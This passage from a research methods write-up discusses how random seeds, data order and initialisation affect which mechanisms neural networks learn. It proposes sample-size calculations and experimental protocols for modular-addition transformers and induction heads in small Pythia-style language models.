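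Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with image classifiers. They trained a network for k steps, made copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then mixed the final weights of two copies, U and V, in varying proportions t and measured the error E of each mixture. The barrier between the copies is

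max over t of E(tU + (1 − t)V) − ½[E(U) + E(V)]

Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at step k if this barrier was below 2 percentage points. They averaged the barrier over three initialisations with three data orders each. When the copies separated at step 0, only the smallest network was stable, and mixtures of the other networks' copies did no better than guessing. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, became stable after 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20%.

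Copies that separate late also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of two networks for the full length from every branching point, restarting the learning-rate schedule each time. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs.

Kwok and colleagues separated sensitivity to the starting weights from ongoing noise by making two copies of a network, slightly changing the weights of one, and training both with exactly the same data order and image alterations. In ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start caused a large barrier between the trained copies. The same changes had a much smaller effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a change about 10% as large as the initial weights still produced a barrier.

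Longer warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) and larger batches reduced this sensitivity, while the Adam optimiser and weight decay increased it. A wider, shallower network with a similar number of parameters was the least sensitive of the variants. Kwok and colleagues suggest that its training is closer to the lazy regime. Even with a longer warm-up, this network diverged after small changes at the start.

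These results affect how to read a variance decomposition. If training is extremely sensitive, every combination of initial weights and data order may lead to a different outcome. Most of the variation then appears in the interaction between weight seed and data order, and neither seed has much average effect. If hardware differences also change the outcome, even runs with identical seeds will differ. A large average effect of the weight seed would mean that a given set of initial weights pushes training towards the same outcome under different data orders.

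However, a barrier between two networks is not evidence that they use different mechanisms, because it can exist only because their neurons are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues looked for a reordering that would reduce the barriers and did not find one, but they note that a better search might. Networks without a barrier between them can also differ, since their internal representations were not identical.

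For questions about mechanisms, researchers should therefore keep the branching design and replace the barrier with a measure of the mechanism, such as the layer where an induction head forms. They would branch several parent runs at each step k and compute

R(k) = variance between parents / (variance between parents + variance among branches of one parent)

R(k) is near 0 if the state at step k hardly affects the outcome, and near 1 if it almost fully determines the outcome. Parent runs differ only in their starting weights at k = 0, but later they also differ in the data they have seen, so a rise in R(k) doesn't show that the starting weights were responsible. To separate the two influences, researchers can train each set of starting weights on several early data orders before branching.

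Stability doesn't always grow with training. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language models BERT and OLMo on new tasks, more pretraining sometimes made the outcome less stable. Those experiments started from pretrained models, so they don't show how stable a language model is while it first forms its circuits.

### Existing models with separate seeds

Van der Wal and colleagues' online collection of Pythia models includes six with 160 million parameters in which the seeds for the data and the starting weights vary separately. Three differ from the original model only in the data seed, and three only in the starting weights. EleutherAI, which released the models, uses the same naming in its description of one of them, *pythia-160m-seed1*. Van der Wal and colleagues also review earlier collections, including 25 BERT models and ten GPT-2 models, but mention none in which the two seeds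 vary separately.

Together with the original model, the six runs cover seven of the 16 combinations of four weight seeds and four data seeds. Each changes one factor at a time, so they cannot reveal an interaction. Estimating one requires a square of four runs, in which both factors take two values:

interaction = y(new weights, new data) − y(new weights, old data) − y(old weights, new data) + y(old weights, old data)

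The ordinary runs numbered 1 to 3 might supply the missing combinations if their initial weights and data order match those of the separated runs with the same number. The names suggest that they match but don't prove it. Researchers could check the weights directly, because every run has a checkpoint from before training, and EleutherAI publishes the data-order files for seeds 0 to 9. Even if the runs match, there would be only three two-by-two comparisons, all sharing the original model, and no identical repeats to distinguish an interaction between weights and data order from hardware noise.

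At 14 and 31 million parameters, the only model listed in the collection without a seed number is labelled "deduped", meaning it was trained on a version of the text with duplicates removed. The numbered runs use the standard version. In a comparison across sizes, treating the unnumbered model as a tenth seed would therefore change the training data as well as the seed.

### How many runs are enough

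Suppose a mechanism forms in 30% of runs with one architecture and 50% with another. The number of independent runs needed per architecture is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the formula gives 93 runs per group. A rise from 30% to 40% would take 356 runs per group, while a rise from 30% to 70% would take only 24.

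Small samples are also weak evidence that a mechanism never forms. If it forms in a fraction q of runs, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Five runs without the mechanism are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, and nine runs with a rate of up to 28%. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 runs.

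Runs that share a weight seed may not be independent. If each draw of initial weights is used for m runs with different data orders, and the results of those runs have a correlation of ρ, the total number of runs required grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five runs per draw and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so an experiment that would need 93 independent runs needs about 280. An experiment that only compares two architectures should therefore use a new draw for nearly every run. Reusing draws is worthwhile for separating the effects of initial weights from those of data order, but this may need its own set of runs.

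Continuous measures can need fewer runs than yes-or-no classifications. By the same standards, about 16 runs in each of two groups are enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation between them. Classifying each network only as "Clock" or "Pizza" would lose this advantage.

### A protocol for modular addition

Small transformers that add modulo 59 allow a nearly complete crossed design, since each run takes little compute and changing the attention dial doesn't change the size of any matrix. The training setup can follow Zhong and colleagues: one layer of width 128, four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons, a learning rate of 0.001 and 20,000 steps on 80% of the sums. However, the fixed attention shares need to be ½ each instead of the original 1, so that the dial doesn't also change the total amount of attention.

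The main experiment takes 100 random draws and trains each with either constant or learned attention at each of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the usual initialisation scale, for a total of 600 runs. Each draw has its own split of the sums into training and test examples, which stays the same in all six conditions.

A second set of 200 runs crosses ten draws with ten splits for each type of attention at the usual scale, and 20 of these runs are repeated exactly. The basic recipe uses the whole training set at every step, so studying data order requires fixing one split, switching to small batches and rerunning the crossed set with ten orders in place of the ten splits.

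Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2, which at their learning rate removes 0.2% of every weight at each step. A weight that receives no other updates therefore halves in about 346 steps, so the decay could erase differences in initialisation scale early in a run of 20,000 steps. To check this, the experiment should repeat the 600 main runs with a weight decay of 0.2, which makes the halving time ten times as long. Another 200 runs at the usual initialisation scale would train on 50% of the sums instead of 80%, to test the effect of the amount of data.

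The experimenter should choose the measures and their thresholds before the main runs. Zhong and colleagues describe distance irrelevance of up to 0.4 as typical of Pizza, but used 0.6 to draw the boundary in their plots, so a network that scores 0.5 would be classified differently under the two thresholds. The main analysis should use the continuous values of distance irrelevance, gradient symmetricity and the difference between each neuron's two phases. It should include every run, even those that fail to generalise or lack circular embeddings, because the factors being tested may affect how often this happens.

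Each run learns a set of frequencies, so the experimenter can count how many frequencies two runs share. Two random sets of four frequencies out of 29 share 0.55 on average. The analysis would compare this baseline with the average overlap between pairs of runs that have the same initialisation draw, the same data split, both or neither.

Three interventions can test the causes and the mechanism directly:

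- **Enlarge one frequency** in the starting embeddings, with both types of attention. If the draw selects frequencies in the same way in both architectures, the chosen frequency should survive in both.
- **Replace the activations for one frequency** with those from another pair that has the same sum. For frequency 1, the pairs (7, 7) and (22, 51) both sum to 14 modulo 59, but the second pair is almost opposite on the circle. Under Pizza, that frequency's contribution to the correct answer should fall to about 3% of its previous size. Under Clock, it should stay the same.
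- **Turn the attention dial during training** in copies of the same run. If the final method follows the new setting even after a late change, the current architecture matters more than the early history.

The following results would support each explanation. More than one explanation could hold at once. For example, architecture might determine which method the network learns, while the random draw of initial weights determines which frequencies it uses.

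| Main influence | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The phase differences and the result of the activation test change with the type of attention for almost every draw and split |
| Initialisation scale | With larger starting weights, networks retain more of their initial embeddings and learn fewer clear circles, under both types of attention |
| Random draw | Runs with the same draw share frequencies across splits, but use the same method as runs with other draws |
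| Data | Runs with the same split share frequencies across draws, or the amount of data changes the method more than attention does |
| Optimiser | Weight decay changes the method or the number of frequencies more than attention or scale does |
| Draw and data in combination | Runs share frequencies only if both the draw and the split are the same |
| Hardware noise | Even identical repeats share few frequencies |

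The design also tests a more exact prediction from the theory of competing frequencies, that multiplying all the starting weights by the same factor changes how quickly the network learns but not which frequencies it learns. Runs with the same random draw of weights and the same data split should therefore learn the same frequencies at the usual scale and at half that scale, provided both scales are small enough for the theory to apply. If they don't, either the starting weights are too large or something outside the theory, such as weight decay, affects which frequencies the network learns.

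### A protocol for a small language model

The mixed keys of Olsson and colleagues, which let an induction head work without a previous-token head, allow a similar comparison in language models. They add only one number per head, the share s, so networks with and without mixed keys can start with all their other weights the same. If s starts at 0.9, the two networks also behave similarly before training. The comparison could test whether the architecture changes how information reaches induction heads, even when both networks become equally good at copying.

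A suitable base is the 14-million-parameter Pythia design, with six layers of width 128 and four heads per layer. Previous-token attention appears after roughly 1,000 steps in these models, so 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, should cover the period of interest. The runs would be:

1. Twenty random draws, each with ordinary and mixed keys, at the usual initialisation scale and at half of it (80 runs).
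2. Five draws crossed with five data orders for each type of key (50 runs), with ten identical repeats.
3. The 20 draws with both types of key and no weight decay (40 runs).
4. The 20 draws with both types of key, trained on text from which most repeated phrases are missing (40 runs).
5. Five parent runs with ordinary keys, branched at steps 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 with four new data orders each (80 partial runs).

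Twenty draws per group are enough to detect a drop from 90% to 50% in how often a route forms, but not a small change. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so all 300 runs together would need slightly less computation than one full training run of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

In the Pythia runs, the data seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. Here it should change only the order, so the experimenter should join the documents into sequences once and then shuffle the sequences. Each branch must copy the optimiser's running averages along with the weights, or the branching itself will disturb training.

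Checkpoints have to be close together to capture brief phases of training. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* describes a rerun that saved the model every 50 steps. The released models' 1,000-step spacing was too coarse to capture a brief early phase when the model does worse than chance at the name-completion task. In the rerun, performance was lowest at step 2,850, between two of the released checkpoints.

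The experimenter can measure previous-token attention with Trott's score, which is the average share of attention that a head gives to the previous token. The onset could be the first checkpoint at which the strongest head reaches half its final score. To test for induction, the experimenter gives the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measures how far the correct token's logit exceeds the average logit. The experimenter can use a few pilot runs, excluded from the final analysis, to set the thresholds for counting a head as a previous-token or induction head.

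Attention scores alone can't show which route a network uses, so each route is tested by blocking it at the end of training. The first intervention replaces the outputs of all previous-token heads at once with their outputs on a text in which the preceding tokens are different. Replacing them one at a time could miss the route, because spare heads can compensate. The second intervention sets s to 1, which removes the mixing of keys. A network counts as using a route if blocking it removes at least half of the induction score, so it may count as using both routes or neither.

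| Main influence | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Blocking the previous-token heads stops induction with ordinary keys, and setting s to 1 stops it with mixed keys, for nearly all draws |
| Initialisation scale | Half-size weights change the onset or the route in a similar way for both types of key |
| Random draw | The route stays the same, while the layer of the strongest head follows the draw across data orders |
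| Data order | The onset or the layer follows the data order across draws |
| Data content | With few repeated phrases, induction forms late or not at all, whatever the type of key |
| Optimiser | Removing weight decay changes the route or the layer more often than the type of key or the scale does |

The branched runs show when the previous-token head's layer is determined. If the layer is the same across branches from step 250, long before the head usually forms, then the starting weights or the earliest batches determined it. If the layer is the same only across branches from step 2,000, events while the circuit forms matter more. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that such interventions may be necessary to connect circuits with phases of training, because the early phases occur at such similar times across seeds that comparing finished runs reveals little.

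The analysis also needs a rule for unusual runs. Van der Wal and colleagues marked a run as an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. It would be reasonable to fix a similar rule in advance here and report results with and without the outliers, because removing them would hide an effect of the architecture if they are more common with one type of key.
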